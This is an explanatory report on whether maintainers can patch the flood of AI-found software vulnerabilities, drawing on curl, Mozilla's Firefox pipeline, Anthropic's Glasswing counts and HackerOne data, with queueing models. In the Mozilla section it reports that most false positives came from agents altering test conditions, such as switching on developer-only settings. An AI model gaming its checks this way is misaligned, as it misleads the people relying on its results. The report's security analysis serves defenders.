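# Can Defenders Keep Pace with AI Bug-Finding? Measuring Cost, False Reports, Patch Quality and Disclosure Limits

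## From suspected flaw to installed fix

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that an attacker can use to crash it, read private data, get past a security check or run commands without permission. Finding one used to take skilled people a great deal of time, but AI systems now do much of the searching. Organisations working with the AI company Anthropic found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Before a finding protects anyone, someone has to check it, write a fix, publish a new version of the program and get that version onto the machines that run it. People, many of them volunteers, still do much of this work, and whether they are keeping pace depends a good deal on what is counted.

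### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is any mistake that makes a program behave wrongly. Most are merely annoying, but a vulnerability is a bug with a security consequence. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* defines an exploit as a way of taking advantage of a vulnerability, and an attack chain as several weaknesses linked so that one step makes the next possible.

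Chains of bugs matter because well-built software has layers of defense. The Firefox browser runs each website's code in a "sandbox", a process with few privileges, and an attacker who takes over that process still has to escape the sandbox. So a single severe bug is usually not enough to compromise the browser, as Mozilla's engineers explain in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

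Whether a bug has a security consequence depends on the project's threat model, a statement of which attackers it defends against and what powers they already have. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other widely used projects, gave an example in an April 2026 post. If a program requires full administrator rights to run, a user who performs an administrator's action with it has gained no new powers, so there is no vulnerability.

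Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) complain in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that public debate uses the word "bug" for very different things and then treats every count as equivalent. Fixed terms help avoid this confusion. A candidate is a suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet. It becomes a report when someone sends it to the people responsible for the software, and a confirmed vulnerability when they accept it as a real security flaw. If they agree that the defect is real but do not consider it a security flaw, it is a plain bug.

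### Maintainers, bounties and public records

Much of this software is open source, meaning its code is public and free to use, and other programs build on it heavily. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gives two examples, Heartbleed and Log4Shell. Each was a defect in one widely reused component, and each endangered many products at once.

A maintainer looks after such a project and decides what changes in it. Daniel Stenberg is the founder and lead maintainer of curl, a data transfer tool and library used in phones, cars and televisions. He works on curl full time, though many maintainers of other projects can work on theirs only in the evenings. Curl receives more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

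Some projects and companies run a bug bounty, a standing offer of money for reported vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, recalls that bounties began when searching for flaws was slow human work and people needed a reason to do it. AI has made reports easier to produce, and some programmes have changed as a result. Curl stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026. Google closed its open-source bounty to new submissions as of 1 October and will reassess it in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, kept its programme but now requires each submission to include a working proof of concept, which is code demonstrating that an attacker could exploit the flaw.

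Developers use severity ratings to decide what to fix first. Mozilla rates a Firefox vulnerability "high" if ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page can trigger it, "moderate" if the victim would have to take unusual and complex steps, and "low" if it is far from harming anyone. "Critical" is technically the same as "high", but Mozilla reserves it for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to be using. Mozilla's engineers mostly infer the rating from the type of crash without building an exploit to test it, which saves time and errs on the side of caution. Raters can disagree, and the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) allows for three separate ratings of one finding, one each from the AI model, an outside security firm and the maintainer.

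Once a fix is out, the project may publish a security advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and identifies the version that fixes it. The flaw may also get a CVE record, an entry in the international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities. Counts of these records can be misleading. Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff, so one record for Firefox 150, CVE-2026-6784, covers 154 of them. Other maintainers release a fix without publishing anything about it.

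The finder of a flaw keeps it private for a period, called the disclosure window, so that the maintainer can fix it before publication. The window has usually been 90 days, but finders are shortening it, partly because AI makes an attacker more likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities in other companies' products, now publishes after 90 days whether or not a fix exists. Its window will shrink to 60 days from 2 February 2027 and 30 days from 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which applies to reports sent from 1 January 2027, generally allows 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure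 policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline and usually requires the maintainer's consent before publication.

### How an AI agent searches code

Automated searches for bugs are decades old. Fuzzing tools feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watch for crashes, while static analysers look for suspicious patterns without running the program. Mozilla's first experiments with language models resembled static analysis. Engineers asked GPT-4 or Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code and point out vulnerabilities, but too many of the answers were wrong for the method to be practical on a large scale.

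Both better models and the harness changed the results. A harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools and run code, so that it can work as an agent. The agent reads a file and forms a hypothesis, for instance that a function keeps using memory after the program has released it. It then builds a test case that should trigger the fault, runs the program and checks the result. If the fault doesn't appear, the agent can revise the hypothesis or drop it. If the program fails as predicted, the agent writes a report and attaches the test so that a person can repeat it.

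Mozilla ran many such agents in parallel, giving each its own temporary virtual machine and one file to search. It then removed duplicates and bugs it already knew about. Microsoft's system, MDASH, divides the work further, using more than 100 specialised agents to find flaws, debate them and prove them, according to The Hacker News (2026).

A successful test is good evidence that something breaks, but weaker evidence that the breakage matters. Stenberg finds AI tools excellent at finding bugs but still poor at understanding security context. CNCF warns of a subtler failure, in which the agent copies part of a project's code into a small program of its own and attacks the copy. This proof of concept runs perfectly but may show nothing about the real application.

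### One finding, stage by stage

CNCF divides the work into four stages: scanning, triage and analysis, developing and releasing fixes, and consumption, in which users adopt the fixes. A case from curl illustrates each stage.

*Scanning.* In May 2026 Stenberg received the results of a scan of curl by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding flaws. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and produced five candidates, which the model labelled "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

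Triaging a report means establishing whether it is real, new and relevant to security, and how serious it is. Curl's security team spent some hours on the five findings. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, one was a non-security bug, and one was a confirmed low-severity vulnerability. The scan's precision, the share of checked findings that prove real, was one in five, or two in five if "real" includes non-security bugs. Stenberg estimates that triage usually takes hours to days per report, and the better reports take longer because they are long and detailed and cannot be dismissed quickly.

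The repair itself is usually quick, but the maintainer also works out when the flaw entered the code, writes the advisory and corresponds with the finder. Curl scheduled the CVE record for the low-severity flaw to appear with the next release, version 8.21.0, in late June. A correction made in the original project, called an upstream patch, can exist for some time before any release contains it. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release, according to a Taiwanese news account, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026).

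*Consumption.* A television that contains a flawed version of curl stays vulnerable after curl releases a fix. The television's maker has to build the new version into its software and send out an update, and the owner has to install it. Tim Willis of Project Zero made this point in TechRadar's *Google says it will start disclosing security issues much quicker than before*, saying that for the end user, the flaw remains until the update is on the device. Security people call the delay between a fix becoming available and its installation the patch gap.

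Fewer public figures are available for the later stages of this process. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, it stood at 37,966 candidates, 5,087 reports sent to maintainers, 3,635 acknowledged and 629 patched upstream. Many of the reports may be too recent to have led to a patch. The count ends with upstream patches, which Anthropic cautions may not be widely installed.

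### Defensive throughput

Defensive throughput is the number of confirmed vulnerabilities closed by a correct, installed fix in a given time. It is the measure that bears most directly on users' safety. It excludes ordinary bugs, patches that leave the flaw partly open, and fixes in releases nobody has downloaded, all of which people often count instead. Because users install fixes gradually, measuring throughput also requires a cut-off, such as the day on which 90% of users have the fix.

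The number of fixes installed each month can stay flat even when bug discovery rises sharply. The invented figures below describe a project whose maintainers can check 100 reports and produce 20 fixes a month. One in five reports is a confirmed vulnerability, and four in five released fixes are installed.

| Per month (invented figures) | Starting point | Ten times the candidates | Ten times the candidates, enough triage for all | Ten times the candidates, poorer quality |
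|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates sent as reports | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reports checked | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 20 | 20 | 200 | 5 |
| Fixes released | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Fixes installed | 16 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

In the second column of figures the extra 900 reports lie unread. In the third, a sponsor pays for enough triage to check them all, and the queue simply forms one stage later, with 180 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for a patch. The last column is the worst case for the project. Precision has dropped to one in twenty, so the same hours of checking yield a quarter of the fixes. As a formula,

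installed fixes = *s* × min(*F*, *p* × min(*R*, *T*)),

where *R* is the number of reports received, *T* the number that maintainers can check, *p* the precision, *F* the number of fixes they can produce and *s* the share of fixes that users install. Raising *R* helps only while *R* is smaller than *T* and the maintainers have fixing capacity to spare.

In real projects, though, the same few people often do both the checking and the fixing, so a surge of reports can reduce *F* as well. On the other hand, a maintainer who can quickly pick out the most serious of 1,000 reports will make better use of the same 20 fixes. Even so, CNCF describes the bottleneck shifting as it does in the table. Many projects are stuck at triage, while Kubernetes, which has more developed procedures, has begun to get stuck at fixing.

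These capacities can also change. Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after more than 100 people had contributed code to the effort. The GitHub and Microsoft pilot instead moved the checking from the maintainers to seven Microsoft researchers, who spent about two days on each project. Both cases involve organisations with paid staff, which most open-source projects lack.

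Observers reach three different views depending on which part of this pipeline they emphasize. The first, expressed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), is that repair cannot keep up, because progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch what AI finds. This would show up as a backlog of valid findings that are known but not yet fixed. The second view is that AI is draining a finite stock of old bugs. Stenberg's remark that new ones in curl are slowly getting harder to find suggests this. If so, the same amount of searching should turn up fewer confirmed vulnerabilities each time. The third view is that bug counts are a poor measure of danger, and that it is better to count the vulnerabilities attackers actually exploit. Pesoli and colleagues lend this view support by arguing that attackers take the cheapest reliable path to their goal, which may be a stolen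 password rather than a new flaw, though they also warn that public incident reports miss some exploitation.

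## The case that repair cannot keep up

The view that repair is falling behind gets stronger as AI reports improve, because a maintainer can simply close a false report, whereas a real flaw needs a patch, a test and a release. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026), Christopher Robinson, chief security architect of the Open Source Security Foundation, says that maintainers' main problem shifted in spring 2026 from junk reports to too many genuine ones.

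Anthropic described the same pressure on 22 May in its first update on Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's strongest bug-finding models. Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Some open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed time to design patches, and Anthropic had not yet managed to pass on 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws. Finding ten times as many people who know a program well enough to change it safely is harder than buying the computing time to search ten times as much code.

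### Repair as a queue

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, turns this argument into a queueing model. Valid findings join a backlog, *B*, and leave it when someone repairs them:

change in backlog = valid arrivals − repairs, or d*B*/d*t* = *a* − *r*.

A team cannot fix more flaws than are waiting, or more than its capacity, *μ*, allows, so the number of repairs is *r* = min(*B*, *μ*). If arrivals, *a*, stay below capacity, the team eventually clears its backlog. While arrivals exceed capacity, the backlog grows by *a* − *μ* each period.

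Suppose a project receives 8 valid reports a week, each takes 5 hours to deal with, and the maintainers have 30 hours a week. They can deal with 6 reports a week, so the backlog grows by 2 a week and reaches 104 after a year. A report that arrives then waits about 17 weeks before the maintainers start the 5 hours of work it needs. Ten more hours a week would stop the growth but leave the backlog at 104. Clearing it over the following year would take 50 hours a week in total.

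Faghani writes valid arrivals as a product, *a* = *θkαAqU*. Here *U* is the number of undiscovered flaws, *A* the size of the target an attacker can reach, *α* the effort that goes into searching, *q* the quality of the search, *k* the factor by which AI speeds it up, and *θ* the share of discoveries worth acting on. The backlog is stable if

*θkαAqU* < *μ*,

and rearranging this gives the critical acceleration factor, the speed-up at which the team stops coping:

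critical *k* = *μ* / (*θαAqU*).

The denominator is the number of valid reports that would arrive each week without AI. If the project above used to receive 4 a week, its critical factor is 6 / 4 = 1.5. At a speed-up of 1.4, the maintainers receive 5.6 reports a week and keep up. At 2, as already described, they receive 8 and the backlog grows by 2 a week. At 10, roughly the speed-up some Glasswing partners reported, it grows by 34 a week. A project can therefore look healthy until shortly before it falls behind.

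This calculation treats *U* as constant, which is reasonable only over a short period because searching removes undiscovered flaws and new code adds them. Faghani's long-run condition is that average arrivals stay below average capacity.

### Triage under overload

A long queue also makes it harder to pick the right report to work on. Faghani defines the triage load, *L*, as valid arrivals divided by the number the team can triage, and triage quality as

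*Q* = 1 / (1 + *γ*(*L* − 1)⁺).

The raised plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. Quality therefore stays at 1 while the team keeps up and falls once *L* passes 1, with *γ* setting how fast. If *γ* is 1 and the example project can triage 6 reports a week, quality is 0.75 when 8 reports arrive a week and 0.15 when 40 do. Faghani divides the team's exposure to attack by *Q*, so 8 reports a week raise exposure by a third and 40 raise it nearly sevenfold, on top of the effect of the longer backlog. The idea is that an overloaded team leaves dangerous flaws waiting behind trivial ones.

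The formula probably understates the load, because it counts only valid reports and false ones also take time to check. If one report in four is valid, the team reads four for every one the formula counts. The exact curve is also a guess, though Faghani says several other shapes gave similar behaviour in preliminary checks, as long as quality fell when overload persisted.

Faghani then simulated 260 connected computer systems over 70 time steps, with AI speeding up the discovery of flaws by factors from 1 to 10. In each step, new flaws appeared, searchers found some of the hidden ones, and teams repaired what they could. Attackers who had broken into one system could spread to its neighbours, and this was easier where the backlog of repairs was long. As discovery sped up, backlogs grew and attackers captured a fifth of the network sooner, with each system weighted by its importance.

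One part of the simulation compares remedies at a speed-up of 8, in a network with a few highly connected hubs. Doubling repair capacity left an average backlog of 0.33 flaws per system and a risk score of 0.66. Segmentation, or weakening the links between systems (here by 60%), left a backlog of 0.88 and a risk score of 0.83. Faghani writes in the abstract that segmentation can beat faster repair in such networks, but in the results table faster repair does better on every measure. These results support investing in repair, but only within the model. Faghani assumed the parameters rather than measuring them, and describes the study as synthetic and its results as qualitative. The equations guarantee that backlogs grow once arrivals exceed repair capacity, but a simulation cannot show whether any actual project has reached that point.

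Researchers can, however, estimate capacity from ordinary records. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, used report and fix dates for open-source bugs and a logistics company's security tickets. They reconstructed the backlog over time and divided the history into periods in which the backlog behaved steadily. For each period, they simulated queues with different numbers of workers and total capacities, and kept the one whose backlog best matched the real one. They report 91–96% accuracy in estimating the resources at work. They also found that arrivals come in bursts and some repairs take extremely long, so a queue can build up even when average arrivals are within capacity.

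Their estimates vary from one period to the next, and AI can change capacity too. Elastic, a software company, says in *Agents vs. agents* (2026) that a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical bounty report. It received more than 1,390 of these reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined, and built an AI triage system whose results match its engineers' judgments 85% of the time. An engineer still makes the final decision on every report. A tool like this speeds up checking reports much more than patching bugs.

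### Anthropic's dashboard from May to November

Anthropic's public count of its open-source findings offers a rough test of the model. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, copied the first version to a security mailing list. By 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 findings to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97. Coopersmith pointed out that "disclosed" means reported privately to the maintainers, not made public. The table compares that version with Anthropic's count for 2 November, when the disclosures covered 680 projects.

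| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Increase | Increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 | 21.3 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 | 532 | 3.2 |
| Disclosed, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | 2,959 | 18.0 |

Over these 164 days the number of unpatched reports tripled, while the share of reports with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%. The security firm Tuskira calculated that there were 25 disclosures and 1.5 repairs a day in roughly the first nine weeks of the programme, a ratio of about 16.5 to 1 (Help Net Security, *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*, 2026). Between May and November the ratio was 6.6 to 1. So maintainers were patching about twice as fast as in spring, but new reports still came in far faster than patches.

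They acknowledged reports in a median of about five hours, according to Tuskira, and seem to have worked on the serious ones first. By 22 May they had patched 75 of an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, or 14%, which leaves 22 patches for the other 1,066 findings, or 2%. The backlog is less alarming than its size suggests because most of it is minor flaws.

The 4,458 open findings cannot all be counted as vulnerabilities awaiting repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm, and it warns that these may include false positives. (Tuskira's "verified" total for May has the same problem, since 1,129 of those 1,596 reports had gone out unvetted.) The 94.2% of reviewed findings that outside firms judged real also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Some recipients also chose to receive a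 large number of reports. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that began in October, sends unreviewed findings to projects that sign up. These carry no mandatory 90-day deadline, and the service is meant for teams with time to spare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026).

Anthropic's November total of disclosures is lower than October's because it stopped counting the many findings that duplicated others of its own. In early October it said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports, and by November the dashboard showed 3,225. The 21 disclosures a day in the table therefore understate how many reports maintainers received, since they had to open the duplicates too.

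In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most of the reports were still within their 90-day disclosure windows, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the repairs were overloaded. The patch count is still a minimum, because Anthropic has to scan the code with Claude to find unannounced fixes. But the disclosure windows explain less than they did, since every report in the May total was more than five months old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, 967 of the 1,596 findings would have no known patch, though some of the 967 may have been false, duplicated or fixed without an announcement.

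An upstream patch also creates work for other people. Tuskira says that one flaw in ImageMagick, an image-processing program, can affect 18 or more packages built from it. Companies commonly spend two to six weeks testing an update to an ordinary software package before they install it. Tuskira estimates that it takes three to five months to get from private disclosure to a fix running in a company's systems. It based this estimate on the length of each step and did not track individual flaws through the process.

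### The dispute over the patched count

Critics of Glasswing use a much lower figure than 629. Anthropic publishes a ledger alongside the dashboard, with one entry per finding. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, counts 217 entries marked "fixed", 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals. Garrity compares the 217 fixes with Anthropic's 37,966 candidates and calls the result a "staggering failure".

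That comparison is unfair to the maintainers, because Anthropic had disclosed only 5,087 of the candidates and maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not been told about. The numerator is also doubtful. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's for a German technology site and found the individual numbers correct. But he points out that the dashboard counts every finding for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, and that the 217 are only part of that total.

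The two counts have differed from the start. Garrity found only 27 fixed entries in June (*Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). The September figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

| | Dashboard: patched upstream | Ledger: fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 97 | 27 |
| Early September 2026 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November 2026 | 629 | 217 |

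Garrity bases his claim that fixes have stalled on the last two rows of the ledger column, where the count rises by only 15. The dashboard count rises by 208 over the same period. His own research gives some reason to prefer the higher figure, because he has traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic. A CVE record doesn't prove that a fix exists, but that many public records would be surprising if maintainers had repaired only the 217 flaws that the ledger lists as fixed.

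A delay in publication might explain part of the gap. In May, Anthropic's practice was to wait around 45 days after a patch before giving full details. If it marks ledger entries "fixed" only then, the count of fixes would omit the most recent patches. At 3.2 patches a day, a 45-day delay would explain only about 150 of the 412 findings in the gap. Anthropic also updates the ledger in occasional large batches, which may add to the delay. It had not responded to questions from Infosecurity Magazine (2026) when the magazine reported the dispute on 11 November.

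In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic was finding many vulnerabilities but that almost none had patches. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Disclosure windows account for some of the secrecy. Anthropic partly addresses the objection by putting a cryptographic hash of each finding in the ledger. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but when the details come out, anyone can check them against it to confirm that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding. Outsiders still can't work out which 629 findings have patches, because the ledger conceals each project's name until the disclosure window closes.

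Part of the backlog is also at Anthropic, before any maintainer is involved. By November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as valid, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 through that route. Some of the rest are duplicates. Others are real flaws that Anthropic has held back because it and its partners have too few reviewers, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Garrity calculated in June that Anthropic would need 2.4 years to send out its candidates at the pace of the first two months, though he accepted that many would not survive triage. This supports the view that human work limits progress, although the people short of time here are the finder's reviewers.

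### Faster repairs and a growing backlog

Repair appears to be lagging even at companies that pay for bug reports, which have more resources than most open-source projects. HackerOne runs bounty programmes for many of these companies. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026), by HackerOne's chief technology officer, counts 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. About a quarter were valid, the same share as before, so the number of real vulnerabilities rose at about the same rate as submissions, but customers fixed only 19% more.

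In September, HackerOne's chief executive reported that organisations were fixing critical vulnerabilities about 50% faster, while the backlog of unresolved critical vulnerabilities had grown nearly 29-fold (Sprague, 2026, *AI floods security teams with findings*). Both can be true because repair time is normally averaged only over the flaws that have been fixed. Suppose a team gets 100 critical reports in a year and fixes 80 of them, in 30 days on average. The next year it gets 180 more, fixes the 70 easiest in 15 days on average and leaves the rest. Its average repair time has halved, but its backlog has grown from 20 to 130.

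Anthropic's figures from May have the same problem. The company said that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but 455 of the 530 it had disclosed had no known patch at the time. An average over the rest is a poor guide to how long those 455 would take. Statisticians have methods that include such unfinished cases.

Aggarwal and Singh, in *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, give a fuller account of HackerOne's data for the twelve months to March 2026. The average time to fix fell by about 80%, while the backlog of valid reports grew more than 21-fold and the critical backlog about 25-fold. They also report that by the end of the period customers were resolving about 46% fewer vulnerabilities each month. This is hard to reconcile with Rice's 19% increase, which comes from the same company and covers much the same period, and neither post explains the difference. Repairs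 fell behind reports on either figure, but a small rise in repairs is a different problem from a fall of nearly half.

The multiples are also hard to interpret because they depend on where the count starts. If HackerOne began its cumulative backlog at zero, a team that left 10 reports unresolved every month would have 10 after the first month and 120 after the twelfth, a twelvefold increase with no change in performance. The share of critical reports that customers resolved is easier to interpret. It fell from over 83% to under 40%. Some of that drop may come from recent reports that customers hadn't had time to resolve, but the drop is still the best evidence in HackerOne's data that repair is falling behind.

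Most of these figures come from companies with something to sell. Anthropic used its May update to promote Claude Security, a product that finds flaws and proposes fixes. It said customers had used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and that they could move faster than open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code. In June HackerOne launched a platform that it says closes the "discovery-remediation gap". VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities matter, so it has a reason to play down large counts of findings. Red Hat's Gunnar Hellekson said in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) that everyone in the industry has a backlog they have never fixed, and Red Hat is building a service to supply patches. The Atlantic Council, a think tank outside the security business,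 reached a similar conclusion. It argued in June that efforts to find flaws will probably fail if they ignore whether projects can respond, but its evidence for the backlog was Anthropic's count from May.

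## The case that a finite stock of old bugs is being drained

A backlog that triples in five months is less alarming if it consists mostly of old flaws that AI tools found but did not create. A correct fix removes a flaw for good, and developers can search their own code first, including unreleased versions. If the backlog is mostly old flaws, the surge of 2026 is a cleanup that will eventually end.

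Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, from April 2026, makes this case most strongly. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before developers have had time to fix it. Mozilla's automated tools used to miss flaws that an expert could find by reading the code, so an attacker could pay for months of expert work to find a flaw that Mozilla didn't know about. Mozilla argues that Claude Mythos Preview closes this gap, because Mozilla has found no kind of flaw that people can find and the model can't. Mozilla also hasn't seen the model find anything that an elite researcher couldn't have found, which matters because a large class of flaws beyond human understanding would make the stock much bigger than anyone supposed. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all.

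Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that defenders gain if they write the patches and get them to users quickly. Two months later, he complained that almost none of Anthropic's findings had patches, so by his account that condition was mostly unmet.

### How Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in a month

Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla then built its own harness on top of the machines and software it used for fuzzing. Engineers first had Opus 4.6 look for ways out of the browser's sandbox while they watched it work and adjusted the instructions. Once this worked, they ran many copies in parallel and later swapped in Mythos Preview. The basic instruction stayed simple: there is a bug in this part of the code, so find it and build a test that triggers it.

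The agents tested suspected bugs on a version of Firefox with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports when a program misuses memory. These reports gave them a clear standard of success. Techzine reports that a second model then reviewed the first one's results. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead counted fewer than 15 false positives in total, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026). Most came from an agent changing the test conditions, for example by switching on a setting meant only for developers. Mozilla adjusted the harness each time to prevent a repeat.

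The findings then entered Mozilla's ordinary process for security bugs. Staff removed duplicates of known problems, triaged the rest, wrote and reviewed patches, tested them and scheduled them for release. The engineers who received the bugs also told the pipeline's builders what needed to change. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its April releases it fixed 423 security bugs:

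| Source of the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The pipeline accounts for about four in five of these fixes. The remaining 78 or so are still roughly three times as many as in a normal month in 2025.

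In earlier years, outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Instead of fixing each case separately, Mozilla changed Firefox to freeze prototypes by default, which removed the whole group of flaws, including any that nobody had found yet. The agents tried this route many times, and Mozilla was also pleased that the change stopped them.

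### What a volunteer project could copy

Mozilla says that anyone can start with a current model and very simple instructions. The search is getting easier to copy, especially now that Anthropic scans some open-source projects for free. But a harness is only part of the pipeline, and the rest has to fit each project's code, tools and procedures. Another limit is that AddressSanitizer detects only memory errors. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and neighbouring posts that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, and that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented 14 of them. For most of the other 67, an agent would need a different way to prove that its finding was correct.

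Mozilla's labour is harder for other projects to copy. At least 100 people wrote code for the effort, and others tested patches and managed releases. By November the Firefox team was spending 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). The team also had free access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Executives at large technology companies have told Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, that they expect to reassign thousands of engineers for months (Jacobs, *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*). Holley accepts that many open-source maintainers have neither the access nor the capacity for this kind of effort.

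Curl shows the same work on a smaller scale. In May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he was spending almost every day on security reports and working longer hours than ever before. In July the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that its maintainers could recover. The length of a temporary surge matters a great deal to a volunteer project, which can't move staff from other work as a large company can.

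### A pool that refills

Faghani describes the stock of undiscovered flaws, *U*, with a simple equation:

change in stock = *η* − *d* − *χ*.

In each period, developers introduce *η* new flaws, searchers discover *d*, and *χ* disappear without anyone finding them, for instance when developers rewrite or delete the code. Mozilla's frozen templates belong under *χ*. If *η* is zero, searching eventually empties the pool. Software that people keep changing has an *η* above zero, so Faghani distinguishes the temporary shock of AI draining the old stock from the permanent flow of new flaws.

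An invented example shows how the two fit together. A large program contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and *χ* is zero for simplicity. Developers add 20 flaws a month and searchers find 2% of the stock a month, also 20, so the stock is steady. Then AI makes searching ten times as effective, so searchers find 20% of the stock a month and discoveries jump to 200. The last column shows the same surge if AI-written code also doubles the number of new flaws to 40 a month.

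| Time since the speed-up | Finds per month, 20 new flaws a month | Finds per month, 40 new flaws a month |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 200 |
| 6 months | 74 | 88 |
| 12 months | 36 | 55 |
| 24 months | 21 | 41 |

If *χ* is zero, then in the long run searchers find flaws exactly as fast as developers make them, no matter how good the search is. Better searching only reduces the number of undiscovered flaws at any time, from 1,000 to about 100 in the first case and 200 in the second.

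If maintainers can fix 50 flaws a month, the backlog in the first case peaks at around 480 after nine months and clears after two and a half years. With 40 new flaws a month, it takes more than six and a half years to clear. Maintainers would see a similar flood of reports for the first six months in either case. A growing backlog in 2026 is therefore consistent with the optimistic view that the cleanup will succeed, although attackers can exploit the flaws in the backlog until maintainers fix them.

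### Signs of depletion in curl

If the stock of old bugs is running down, repeated scans of the same program should find fewer flaws. The flaws should also be newer, because only recent changes will still contain many. They should be less serious too, assuming searchers and maintainers deal with the dangerous ones first. Curl is a good place to look for these signs because Stenberg publishes so much about it.

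Successive AI scans of curl give mixed evidence. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find about 50 real bugs, according to the Swedish journal Elektroniktidningen. Several AI tools together led to between 200 and 300 fixes over eight to ten months. Mythos Preview then found one vulnerability and about 20 other bugs in May 2026. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) attributes the low count partly to earlier tools having found the easy bugs. This decline suggests depletion, but in November Anthropic's OSS Scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities, of which curl confirmed five and accepted another 36 as ordinary bugs. The scans used different tools, amounts of searching and thresholds for reporting a problem, so neither the fall nor the rise is strong evidence of how many bugs remain.

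The May scan also shows the risk of reading too much into one scan that finds little. Mythos Preview's single find prompted a community effort to look for more, and curl's next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities. One of them dated from March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

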